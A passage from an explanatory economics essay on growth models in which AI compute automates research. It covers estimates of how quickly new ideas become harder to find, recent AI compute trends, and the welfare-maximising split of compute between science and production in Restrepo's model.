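*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) examines the case in which only people do research and their number shrinks. Technology then has a ceiling, because Z^β is a running total of research and future research can add only a finite amount to it. If the number of scientists falls by 1 percent a year, for example, all future research equals 100 years' work by today's number of scientists.

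If compute keeps growing, computers remove the ceiling, because they can add to total research without limit. In the earlier economy with β = 3, scientists are improving technology by 1 percent a year and their number is falling by 1 percent a year. On their own, they could never raise technology more than 59 percent above its present level. Suppose this economy also has computers that can do every research task but at first do only a thousandth as much research as the scientists, and that research compute grows by 20 percent a year.

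The computers make little difference for decades. After 40 years, technology is 1.35 times its starting level, compared with 1.26 times if scientists had worked alone. But after 60 years, it is about 3 times its starting level, compared with 1.33 times for scientists alone.

Total output can therefore keep growing at g_Q(1 + 1/β) while the population declines, and output per person grows even faster. But people currently design the chips, build the data centres and run the power stations that supply the compute. As the population declines, either fewer people would have to keep expanding all of this, or machines would have to take over that work too. Restrepo's second premise, that compute keeps growing, assumes that one of these happens.

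### Why today's chip growth is not a forecast

Besides Restrepo's two premises about AGI and the growth of compute, Proposition 10 assumes that β is constant and that doubling the research done at the same time doubles progress. The growth rates of technology and output then approach g_Q/β and g_Q(1 + 1/β) in the long run, but the proposition does not establish how long this takes. Thompson and colleagues argue that if compute grows more slowly than expected, the transition may matter much more than the final state, which could be a long way off.

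Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a series of short analyses called *Data Insights*. An entry from November 2026 put the growth of AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If the formula applied to this growth with β = 3, total output would rise 3.6-fold every year.

The calculation fails because the formula holds only when human work is negligible compared with compute. Suppose computers could do every task tomorrow, but human work was still equivalent to 100 times the existing stock of compute. Multiplying that stock by 2.6 would raise the combined total from 101 to 102.6 units, or by 1.6 percent. With technology unchanged, output would also rise by 1.6 percent. In today's economy, where only people can do some bottleneck tasks, adding compute also has diminishing returns.

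AI chips are also only one part of Q. Even for AI chips alone, the growth rate depends on what one measures. The November entry also reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because that measure rose faster than the chips' raw computing power. In the formula, this would mean a 7.7-fold rise in output instead of a 3.6-fold one. The theory counts raw computations, but the example shows how sensitive the answer is to the choice.

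The growth rate has not been constant either. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

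Much of this growth has come from higher spending, which cannot outpace the economy indefinitely. Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2023 to greater investment in compute, while more efficient hardware accounted for a 45-fold gain. They also note that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. The chips that now run AI systems kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Without further gains in efficiency, doubling compute would about double its cost.

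That cost is already large compared with the income of the companies paying it. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* collection found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Companies can borrow to keep building for a while, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit compute growth over longer periods.

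The forecast depends on β as well as g_Q, so it would still be very uncertain even with a reliable long-run figure for g_Q. If compute grows by 20 percent a year, output eventually grows by 40 percent a year with β = 1, by 26.7 percent with β = 3 and by 22 percent with β = 10.

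## How much harder new ideas become to find

Nobody can observe β directly, so economists infer it from the amount of research that past progress took. The simplest estimate assumes a steady path, on which technology grows at a constant rate. Write g_R for the growth rate of research input. On this path g_Z = g_R/β, so

return to research = g_Z / g_R = 1/β

If research input grows by 6 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, the return to research is one third and β is 3. This return, 1/β, is also the growth bonus in g_Y/g_Q = 1 + 1/β.

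Technology rarely grows at an exactly constant rate, but β can still be calculated from research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by research input. By the equation for technology, research productivity equals Z^(−β), so it falls at the rate β × g_Z even while growth is speeding up or slowing down. Dividing the rate of decline by g_Z gives β.

### Research effort and its results

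In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity in the US economy, computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. They divided research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree to estimate how many graduates the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure at length in a working paper with the same title.

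Research effort is measured as spending divided by wages because wages rise with technology. A laboratory that never changes its staff spends more every year as wages rise, so correcting only for consumer prices would make its research effort appear to grow. Dividing by wages also gives some weight to talent. If a field hires its best people first and later recruits earn less, each later recruit counts as less than one researcher.

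For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth not explained by labor, skills and capital. They take research spending from the national accounts, which include the cost of creating software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of that fall reflects the rise in effort, since TFP growth fell by less than half. Research productivity declined by slightly more than 5 percent a year while TFP grew by about 1.5 percent, which gives a β of 3.4.

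The published estimate of β is slightly lower, at 3.1, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) expresses the same result as a return of about 0.32. The return barely changes after allowing for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time. With a parallel-research exponent p of 0.75, β falls to 2.4 and the return, now p/β, is 0.31.

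For chips, Bloom and colleagues use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, 35 percent a year, stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014 while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, because chips improved so quickly. But β is only 6.8/35, or 0.2, which means that each doubling of density raised the research needed for the next by only about 15 percent.

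Corn yields, by contrast, grew by only about 1.4 percent a year, while research productivity fell by 6 to 10 percent a year, depending on which research spending the estimate includes. The table summarises the working paper's results, with ranges where the paper gives more than one estimate.

| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 |
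| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | between a 1.3% rise and a 3.4% fall | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | none |
| Cancer mortality | 1975–2006 | 0.6% to 5.7% | none |
| Heart disease mortality | 1968–2011 | 3.7% to 7.2% | none |
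| Publicly traded US firms | three decades | 4.5% to 14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

Medicine has no β because its results are not measured as a percentage growth rate. A count of new drugs, for instance, has no natural level of technology to compare it with. The ranges for cancer and heart disease come from using two measures of research, scientific publications and clinical trials.

The results for single products are also evidence against the rival growth models in which improving any one product never requires more researchers. Research productivity fell within chips and within most crops, and fewer than 5 percent of the firms had roughly constant research productivity. The firm data are the weakest evidence, because Bloom and colleagues infer new ideas from growth in sales, employment or market value, which can change for many other reasons. Their main sample also leaves out decades in which a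 firm shrank. When they relaxed that restriction for sales, research productivity declined by 8.9 to 10.3 percent a year instead of 11.1 percent.

### How reliable the estimates are

The chip result depends on which firms' research is counted. Across the broader samples of firms, research effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, which puts β between 0.14 and 0.22. Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold, so the blog Nintil raises the possibility that Intel became worse at research rather than ideas becoming harder to find. But Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so the increase mostly reflects its growth from a small company into a large one. Intel's data alone would give a β of about 0.4, still far below the value for the economy.

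A more serious problem is that the cases are not a random sample of technologies. Bloom and colleagues could study only fields in which they could match progress to the research behind it. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and many other things.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, regard dividing one growth rate by another as suitable only for rough calculations. They propose, as a minimum standard, that any measure of research input should predict progress better than a model in which research has no effect. They report that often no available measure meets this standard. Research and technology both tend to rise over time, so even a long series can contain little information about how one affects the other.

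A 2018 meta-analysis by Neves and Sequeira found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas, which suggests a β well below 3. A second meta-analysis by the same pair found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Both findings can be consistent with a low return for the whole economy, because a low p can keep p/β low even when β is low.

TFP is a questionable measure of knowledge because it contains everything that the other terms in the calculation miss. Jones notes that TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades, although their stock of ideas clearly did not shrink, and attributes the decline to labor and capital going to less productive uses. In the United States, TFP growth probably overstates the growth of ideas. Jones credits better allocation with 0.3 of the 1.3 points of annual TFP growth since 1950. If ideas account for only 1.0 of every 1.3 points,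 and research productivity fell at the same rate, β rises from 3.1 to about 4 and the growth bonus drops from 0.32 to 0.25.

Estimates of TFP also depend on how economists value schooling, divide income between labor and capital, and estimate past output. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's TFP growth between 1978 and 2004. One is 3.6 percent a year, and the other, which assumes higher output in 1978, is near zero. Disagreements like this would make β harder to estimate for the whole world than for the United States, where output figures are much less contested.

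Jones suspects that official figures undercount research, since they usually leave out the work of starting a new firm. Missing a constant share of research would not affect the estimate of β, because the method uses growth rates. But if the figures capture a larger share now than they did in the 1930s, research effort has grown less than they suggest, and the estimate is too high.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, raises a more basic objection by asking why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark for ideas. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" With a β of 0.2, adding a fixed number of transistors to a chip becomes easier as chips improve, whereas with a β of 3 even fixed steps become harder. The choice of benchmark affects how one describes the evidence,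 but the growth formula needs percentage rates either way.

### Returns in AI software

Returns to research appear to be much higher in AI software than in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in AI software by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Between 2019 and 2026, for example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on text prediction fell 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

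Growth in research input is calculated by adding the growth rates of staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research, each weighted by its share of spending. This weighting relies on the assumption that a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of inputs for its research. In that case, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 percent.

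Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year. The return is then ln(3)/ln(3) = 1, so β is also 1. Each number is a rough choice from a wide range:

- Estimates of algorithmic progress run from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10-fold for all the methods developers use. With research input still tripling, the return would be anywhere from 0.37 to 2.1.
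- Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year. If staff only doubled, and accounted for half of spending, the return would be 1.2.

Better data would narrow these ranges, but the laboratories publish little of it. Headcounts include employees who do no research, and estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024. No outside figures exist for spending on AI systems that do research, which may now be the fastest-growing input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Figures for total research spending would not be enough either, because no standard price index fits a budget in which compute becomes cheaper and salaries do not. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on each input and their own price index.

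Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets nearly the same return from a different measure of progress, the compute needed to run a model rather than train it. The main source tracks the compute models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and implies a roughly 3.2-fold improvement a year. Because this source covers few models over a short period, Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from training and obtains 2.5-fold. Laboratory staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07. The 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 2.52, equivalent to a β between 0.4 and 2.2.

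The two central estimates agree partly by luck. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input, and with the tripling that Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return would be 0.84. A return above one is especially important for whether AI progress can accelerate without more compute, but the difference between 0.84 and 1.07 matters much less for the growth formula.

Estimates for other kinds of software are similar. Tadepalli lists published returns of about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, again with wide ranges. Erdil and colleagues obtain 0.83 for chess, using Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers have steadily reduced the computation needed for a given standard of play. Its efficiency jumped in 2020 when they added neural networks. One jump can dominate an estimate based on a decade of data, so Erdil and colleagues fit a model that allows for sudden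 jumps. They also point out that the research input could include only the few people who work on leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster, which makes the return look lower.

All of these estimates cover short periods of rapid change, when the steady-path formula is least reliable. If progress is still accelerating in response to a recent surge in research, g_Z is below its steady-path value, so g_Z/g_R understates the return.

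### What each value implies for output

The table applies the growth formula to values of β from different fields. The third column shows how much research input would have to rise to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate after technology doubles.

| Field that the value comes from | β | Research needed after technology doubles | g_Y/g_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much | 6.0 |
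| AI training algorithms | 1.0 | 2 times | 2.0 |
| Sales of US firms | 1.1 | 2.1 times | 1.9 |
| Chess engines | 1.2 | 2.3 times | 1.8 |
| US economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 1.3 |
| Corn yields, higher estimate | 7.2 | 147 times | 1.1 |

Only the US figure measures something close to Z, the technology that multiplies all production. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double the output of farms and hospitals. If a 1 percent improvement in chips raises total output by only 0.1 percent, the bonus from chip research falls from 5 to 0.5. The first row therefore describes a hypothetical economy in which all technology improves as easily as chip density and each 1 percent improvement raises total output by 1 percent.

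The same goes for AI software. In Restrepo's model, better algorithms lower the compute requirement α, which eventually stops falling. A β of 1 for algorithms may be good evidence about how soon computers can take over research, but it is poor evidence about how hard it will be to improve materials, medicines or power stations afterwards. The evidence best supports a multiple of about 1.3 for the long-run formula. The lower estimate for cotton has no multiple because its β is negative, which means that ideas become easier to find and no steady path exists.

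### If machines do the searching

The US estimate is based on a limited range of technology levels. At 1.5 percent a year, TFP rose about 3.6-fold between 1930 and 2015. If computers raised technology growth to 6.7 percent a year, TFP would rise another 3.6-fold in 19 years, and after that the total rise would be larger than any in the data. Chip density, by contrast, rose about three-million-fold during the period studied, so there is much more evidence that its β held steady.

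The estimates also come from research in which people did most of the thinking. To apply them to AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, experiments and AI researchers add to a single quantity of research effort, which has the same effect whatever its source. Tadepalli objects that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Restrepo's list of tasks avoids part of the problem, because compute counts towards a task only once computers can do it. But it still treats a unit of work as equally useful whether a person or a computer did it.

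Machines might simply be better researchers, which would raise the level of technology but leave β unchanged. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions one advantage, the ability to reuse old data, that would probably have this effect. To lower β, machines would have to weaken the link between advancing technology and falling research productivity.

AI systems might lower β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, by reducing the time spent learning existing knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones showing that inventors now file their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they can add to what is known. Each generation of people has to repeat this learning, whereas developers can train an AI system once and copy it. Nobody has measured how much of β comes from this burden. If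 it accounted for half and AI systems avoided it entirely, β would fall from 3.1 to about 1.6, and output would grow 1.6 times as fast as compute instead of 1.3 times.

New methods might also open fields in which ideas are still becoming easier to find. Productivity in some areas of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. A steady supply of such fields would hold β down, though the US figure already includes the benefits of every new field since 1930, such as electronics and genetic engineering.

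Some of the measured decline may reflect the kind of research firms choose to do, rather than ideas becoming harder to find. Bloom and colleagues suggest that established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research, which protects their market position without producing much that is new. This would make the true β lower than the estimate. Automation alone would not remove the effect, because a firm could use its computers for defensive research too.

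There are also reasons to expect a higher β. AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed. As a field approaches such a limit, β stops being constant and rises without bound.

AI systems might also choose different ideas to pursue. In a simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, AI makes existing ideas easier to combine, but firms choose to combine ideas that are more alike. Beyond a certain level of automation, this narrowing outweighs the benefits and knowledge grows more slowly. The simulation varies the share of research that AI does, not the level of technology, so it mainly suggests that AI could be less productive at finding ideas. β would rise only if the narrowing became worse as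 technology advanced.

Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents working alone on algorithms may quickly run into diminishing returns. They cite a model that compares research to picking apples, in which AI can reach only up to a certain height. It quickly clears the lower branches and then makes little progress, however much compute it has. Estimates of β from this phase would be very high. A more capable system would reach higher, so the long-run value of β depends on whether AI's reach grows as fast as the apples within reach run out.

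## The best division of compute between science and production

The long-run growth rate is the same for every constant science share between zero and one, but the share affects the level of output. Using more compute for research improves technology but leaves less compute for production. Restrepo derives the share that maximises welfare. This share depends on β, how fast compute grows and how much society cares about the future.

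### The share that gives the most output in the long run

Once human work is negligible, technology is proportional to (λQ)^(1/β), and output is proportional to technology multiplied by (1 − λ)Q. For any given amount of compute, long-run output is therefore proportional to

λ^(1/β) × (1 − λ)

This is zero if science gets no compute and zero if it gets everything. It is largest at

λ = 1/(1 + β)

which is 25 percent when β = 3. Suppose an economy at this share moves another 1 percent of its compute from production to science. Research compute rises from 25 to 26 percent of the total, an increase of 4 percent, which eventually raises technology by about a third as much, or 1.3 percent. Production compute falls from 75 to 74 percent of the total, which is also a drop of 1.3 percent. The two effects cancel, so there is nothing more to gain. Below 25 percent, the gain in technology would be larger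 than the loss of production compute, and above 25 percent it would be smaller.

The table shows how much long-run output an economy gives up by choosing a share other than the best one. Output grows at the same rate in every row, so an economy with lower output reaches any given level a fixed time later. The delays are based on annual growth of 20 percent in compute and 26.7 percent in output.

| Science share (β = 3) | Long-run output relative to the maximum | Equivalent delay |
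|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 3.0 years |
| 5% | 74% | 1.1 years |
| 12% | 92% | 4 months |
| 25% | 100% | none |
| 50% | 84% | 8 months |
| 75% | 48% | 2.7 years |

Large mistakes in dividing compute cause surprisingly short delays. If compute grew by 20 percent a year, an economy that used only 1 percent of it for science would end up three years behind one that used 25 percent. If compute grew by 5 percent a year, the delays would be four times as long.

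Phelps (1964), in *Models of Technical Progress and the Golden Rule of Research*, treated research as a kind of investment and derived a counterpart to the "golden rule" of saving, the saving rate that gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain. The share 1/(1 + β) plays the same role in Restrepo's model. The same share can also arise when people do the research. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes an economy in which a fraction s of the workforce does research, so output per person is proportional to (1 − s) times a power of the stock of ideas. If that power is 1 and doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas, the same calculation gives s = 1/(1 + β).

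### Why impatience lowers the share

The golden rule compares only long-run levels and does not account for the time needed to reach them. Moving compute into science lowers output immediately, but the gain in technology builds up over years.

Suppose an economy with β = 3 has long used 25 percent of its compute for science and then cuts this share to 23 percent. Production compute rises from 75 to 77 percent of the total, so output immediately rises by 2.7 percent. Technology then gradually falls behind the path it would have followed without the cut. If compute grows by 20 percent a year, output stays above its own no-cut path for about 15 years. After that it is lower, but never by more than 0.15 percent.

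A society that gives the near future even slightly more weight than the distant future would make this trade. The long-run loss from a small cut is tiny because output barely changes near its maximum. The best share therefore never exceeds 1/(1 + β), but approaches it as people become more patient.

### What the planner maximises

To find the best share, Restrepo imagines a planner who controls all the compute and wants to make total welfare as large as possible. Firms may divide compute quite differently. Welfare is the sum, over all future time, of

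e^(−ρt) × Y^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where people consume all output as it is produced. When γ = 1, the logarithm of Y replaces the fraction.

The discount rate ρ measures impatience. With ρ = 2 percent a year, the planner gives welfare 35 years from now half as much weight as welfare today.

The curvature γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people become richer. When consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth 1/2^γ as much. With γ = 0, an extra unit is worth the same at any income. With γ = 1, it is worth half as much to people who are twice as rich, so a 1 percent gain has the same value at any income. With γ = 2, it is worth a quarter as much to them, so a 1 percent gain is worth half as much.

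The planner treats technology only as a benefit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead studies a single AI laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In its model, advances in capability bring a risk of catastrophe.

### Two conditions that determine the share

Under the best plan, an hour of compute must be worth the same in science as in production, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving some of it. Technology must also earn a return equal to the discount rate, like any other investment. A higher return would mean that the economy was doing too little research.

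To compare the two uses of compute, the planner needs to know what technology is worth. Let V be its value in years of output. If V is 4, raising technology by 1 percent today is worth as much as raising this year's output by 4 percent.

In production, 1 percent more compute raises output by 1 percent. In science, 1 percent more compute raises the yearly improvement in technology by 1 percent. Since technology improves at the rate g_Z, this is worth g_Z × V as much as a 1 percent rise in output. But 1 percent of research compute and 1 percent of production compute are different amounts, in the ratio λ to 1 − λ. An hour of compute is therefore worth the same in both uses when

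λ / (1 − λ) = g_Z × V

The second condition determines V. A 1 percent improvement in technology adds 1 percent to output straight away, but the value of this gain shrinks over time for three reasons:

- The planner discounts the future at the rate ρ.
- The lead fades. Z^β is a running total of past research and grows at the rate g_Q, so a one-off addition becomes a smaller and smaller part of it. When compute grows by 20 percent a year, the lead halves about every 3.5 years.
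- People become richer. If γ is above 1, the value of a 1 percent gain in output falls at the rate (γ − 1) × g_Y. If γ is below 1, it rises.

The total value of a gain that shrinks at a constant rate is one divided by that rate, so

V = 1 / (ρ + g_Q + (γ − 1) × g_Y)

Restrepo's proof reaches the same result using the value of one unit of Z instead of the value of a 1 percent improvement. The proof uses λ for both the science share and the value of one unit of Z.

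Combining the two conditions, and using the fact that g_Z + g_Q = g_Y, gives

λ* = g_Z / (ρ + γ × g_Y)

Replacing g_Z with g_Q/β and g_Y with g_Q(1 + 1/β) then gives the formula in Restrepo's Proposition 11:

λ* = g_Q / (βρ + (1 + β)γg_Q)

In the standard economic theory of saving, ρ + γ × g_Y is the interest rate, because people who are impatient and expect to be richer need a reward for postponing consumption. In the shorter version, the best science share is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the interest rate.

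If g_Q = 20 percent, ρ = 2 percent, β = 3 and γ = 1, technology grows by 6.7 percent a year and output by 26.7 percent. The value of a gain in technology shrinks by 2 + 20 = 22 percent a year, so V is 4.5 years of output. Multiplying V by 6.7 percent gives 0.30, so science gets 30 units of compute for every 100 that production gets, or 23 percent of the total. Dividing technology's growth rate by the interest rate, 6.7/28.7, also gives 23 percent.

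With γ = 2, the value of the gain shrinks faster, by an additional 26.7 percentage points a year. V falls to 2.1 years of output, and the best share of compute for science falls to 12 percent.

### What moves the share

The next table gives the best share for several values of β, again with g_Q = 20 percent and ρ = 2 percent.

| β | Ceiling, 1/(1 + β) | Best share if γ = 1 | Best share if γ = 2 |
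|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 82% | 41% |
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 24% |
| 3 | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 9% | 8% | 4% |

A higher β lowers the best share of compute for science because extra research then achieves less. Estimates of β are about 3 for the US economy but much lower for some individual technologies, which makes the best share much more uncertain.

The curvature of utility, γ, matters just as much. Research mostly benefits people in the future, who will be far richer in this economy because output grows to 14 times its current level in ten years. The planner gives a 1 percent gain in output ten years from now 82 percent of the weight of the same gain today if γ = 1, but only 6 percent if γ = 2.

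In the examples, impatience (ρ) affects the best share less than γ does. With β = 3 and γ = 1, raising ρ from 2 to 5 percent lowers the best share only from 23 to 21 percent. Doubling γ lowers it to 12 percent, and ρ would have to rise to almost 29 percent to have the same effect. A planner who devotes little compute to research may therefore be perfectly patient but reluctant to make sacrifices for people who will be much better off.

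Faster growth in compute raises the share, but only because it makes impatience less important. The formula can be rewritten as

λ* = 1 / (βρ/g_Q + (1 + β)γ)

so the growth rate of compute matters only in comparison with ρ. When compute grows quickly, technology approaches its new path sooner after an increase in research, and there is less waiting to discount. With β = 3 and γ = 1, the best share is 10 percent if compute grows by 1 percent a year, 19 percent if it grows by 5 percent and 24 percent if it grows by 40 percent.

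Restrepo assumes that γ stays the same however rich people become. Thompson and colleagues note that the model leaves out satiation points, beyond which people want no more of something, and positional goods, which people value because they have more of them than others do. If extra output lost its value faster as people approached satiation, γ would in effect rise over time, and the best science share would fall. The assumption would be tested quickly in an economy growing by 26.7 percent a year, because output would be about 200 times as high after 20 years.

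### When there is no best share

The formula is valid only if

ρ > (1 − γ) × g_Y

which is the same as requiring the interest rate to exceed the growth rate of output. If it doesn't, welfare grows faster than the planner discounts it, and its sum over all future time is infinite. This happens for every constant share between zero and one, so the planner cannot use total welfare to choose among them.

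The condition holds for any positive ρ if γ = 1, and even for ρ = 0 if γ is above 1. If γ is below 1, it can require a very high rate of impatience, ρ. For example, if γ = 0.5 and output grows by 26.7 percent a year, ρ would have to exceed 13.3 percent. At the same growth rate, if ρ = 2 percent, γ must be above about 0.93.

The condition holds exactly when λ* is below the ceiling of 1/(1 + β). For γ = 0.5, β = 3 and ρ = 2 percent, the formula gives a science share of 43 percent. The ceiling is 25 percent, so the condition fails and the 43 percent is meaningless.

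*Growth and Ideas* contains a similar condition for an economy in which people do the research. The discount rate there must also exceed the population growth rate, because Jones adds up the welfare of a growing number of people. Faster growth in technology makes such conditions harder to meet when γ is below 1. A value of γ that meets them in an economy growing by 2 percent a year may fail to when growth is above 20 percent, and the planner's problem then has no solution.

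### The formula in the earlier draft

In a draft dated October 3, 2025, Restrepo gave a different formula:

λ* = 1 / (1 + β + ρ)

This formula cannot be right in general, because it adds β, a pure number, to ρ, a rate per unit of time. With β = 3 and ρ = 2 percent a year, it gives 24.9 percent. The same discount rate is 200 percent a century, so measuring time in centuries would change the answer to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or 16.7 percent, even though the economy is the same.

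The October 22 version contains the corrected formula, in which ρ appears only in comparison with another yearly rate, g_Q. For γ = 1, the two formulas agree only if the unit of time is 1/g_Z, which is 15 years in the example. The draft formula also leaves out γ, so it always gives a share close to the ceiling when ρ is a few percent a year. With β = 3 and γ = 2, the draft formula gives science about twice as much compute as the corrected one.

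### Why science may come first

λ* is the share that the economy should reach in the long run. The best share at the start depends on how advanced technology is relative to the available compute. Restrepo measures this with

m = B × Q / Z^β

where B is the amount of research that one unit of compute produces. m is the rate at which technology would grow if all compute did research. It is high when there is a lot of compute and the remaining problems are still fairly easy. On the long-run path, m equals the interest rate, which is 28.7 percent a year in the example with β = 3 and γ = 1.

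If m starts above its long-run level, science should get more than λ* at first. Suppose computers have been doing only production work when someone discovers how to automate research. The economy then has far more compute than is normal for its level of technology, and a little research brings large improvements. As technology catches up, new ideas become harder to find, m falls and compute moves back into production.

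The following table shows the best plan when m starts at four times its long-run level, so technology starts 37 percent below its long-run path. The figures are numerical solutions of Restrepo's equations with β = 3, γ = 1, ρ = 2 percent and g_Q = 20 percent.

| Years | Best science share | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 56% |
| 1 | 37% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% |
| 5 | 25% | 8% |
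| Long run | 23% | 6.7% |

At first, output is a third lower than it would be if science got 23 percent of compute from the beginning, but after about two years it is higher. Most of the adjustment happens within five years because compute grows so fast in this example.

Restrepo's proof uses a phase diagram, a graph in which each point is a possible state of the economy and arrows show how that state would change. One axis shows m and the other shows production's share of compute, 1 − λ. Along one curve m stays constant, and along another production's share stays constant. The curves cross at the economy's long-run position.

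The arrows follow from the two conditions for the best plan, but most of the paths that they trace are not solutions. For any starting value of m, only one initial share leads to the crossing point:

- If production starts with too much compute, technology advances too slowly and m rises. Production's share then keeps increasing until it would have to exceed 100 percent, which is impossible.
- If production starts with too little, its share dwindles towards zero. The economy ends up using nearly all its compute to improve technology that it hardly uses.

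The second kind of path is feasible but wasteful. Restrepo rules it out with the transversality condition, a standard requirement that the discounted value of the stock of technology shrink to zero in the long run. On these paths, that value grows at the rate g_Q. The path to the crossing point slopes downwards, so a higher m goes with a smaller production share and a larger science share.

The same diagram implies that science's share of compute should start below λ* if m is low, that is, if technology is already advanced relative to compute. The October 3 draft said that science has priority during the transition, but the later version limits this claim to economies that start "below the scientific frontier" given their research resources.

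We can't easily tell from m alone whether a real economy would start there, because the equations behind the diagram leave out human work. As long as people still do much of the work, the number of people doing each kind also matters, and very few do research.

Suppose there are 10 million researchers and 3.5 billion production workers, and technology is growing by 1 percent a year. Enough new compute to do the work of 10 million people would raise output by about 0.3 percent if it were used in production. If it were used in science, it would double research and add another percentage point to the yearly growth of technology. After three and a half months, the improvement in technology would be worth as much as the extra production, and it would still be increasing.

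This is a strong argument for using early compute for science, but it depends on the assumption that replacing a researcher takes no more compute than replacing a production worker. If it took a hundred times as much, the same compute would add only 0.01 percentage points to the growth of technology, and output would take about 29 years to catch up. Which kind of work an economy should automate first therefore depends heavily on how much compute each requires.

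## How compute is divided in practice

In the example with β = 3 and γ = 1, Restrepo's planner puts 23 percent of compute into science. Real economies have no such planner, and companies decide how to use most of the world's AI compute. They compare what research would earn them with what the same compute would earn from customers, without counting what the research would be worth to everyone else.

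### Why markets can do too little research or too much

A company rarely keeps the full value of a discovery. Rivals imitate it, customers pay less for the new product than it is worth to them, and later researchers build on it for free. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that US innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Economists call the benefits that go to others spillovers, and firms that ignore them do too little research.

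But firms also ignore some of the losses their research causes others. If five laboratories race to solve the same problem, each hopes to win the whole reward, although society needs only one solution. This duplication is one reason the parallel-research exponent p may be below 1. A firm can also profit by taking a rival's customers. A drug that works slightly better than an existing one may take over the entire market, even though patients gain only the slight improvement.

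Firms also use up easy ideas. When β is above 1, each discovery makes later ones harder, and the firm that made it does not pay for the extra work. This effect can be large in Restrepo's model. Suppose a firm could collect everything its discovery added to output, forever. In the example, these earnings would grow by 20 percent a year along with compute, and the interest rate is 28.7 percent, so the discovery would be worth 1/(0.287 − 0.2), or about 11.5 times its first year's earnings. The planner values it at only 4.5 times those first-year earnings, because the planner counts the extra work it adds to later research.

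If all firms could collect this much, they would put 43 percent of compute into science, nearly twice the planner's share of 23 percent. They would match the planner's share if they kept about two fifths of the earnings, and would choose 7 percent if they kept a tenth. If they kept 2 percent, Nordhaus's figure, they would put less than 2 percent of compute into science.

### Estimates of the social return

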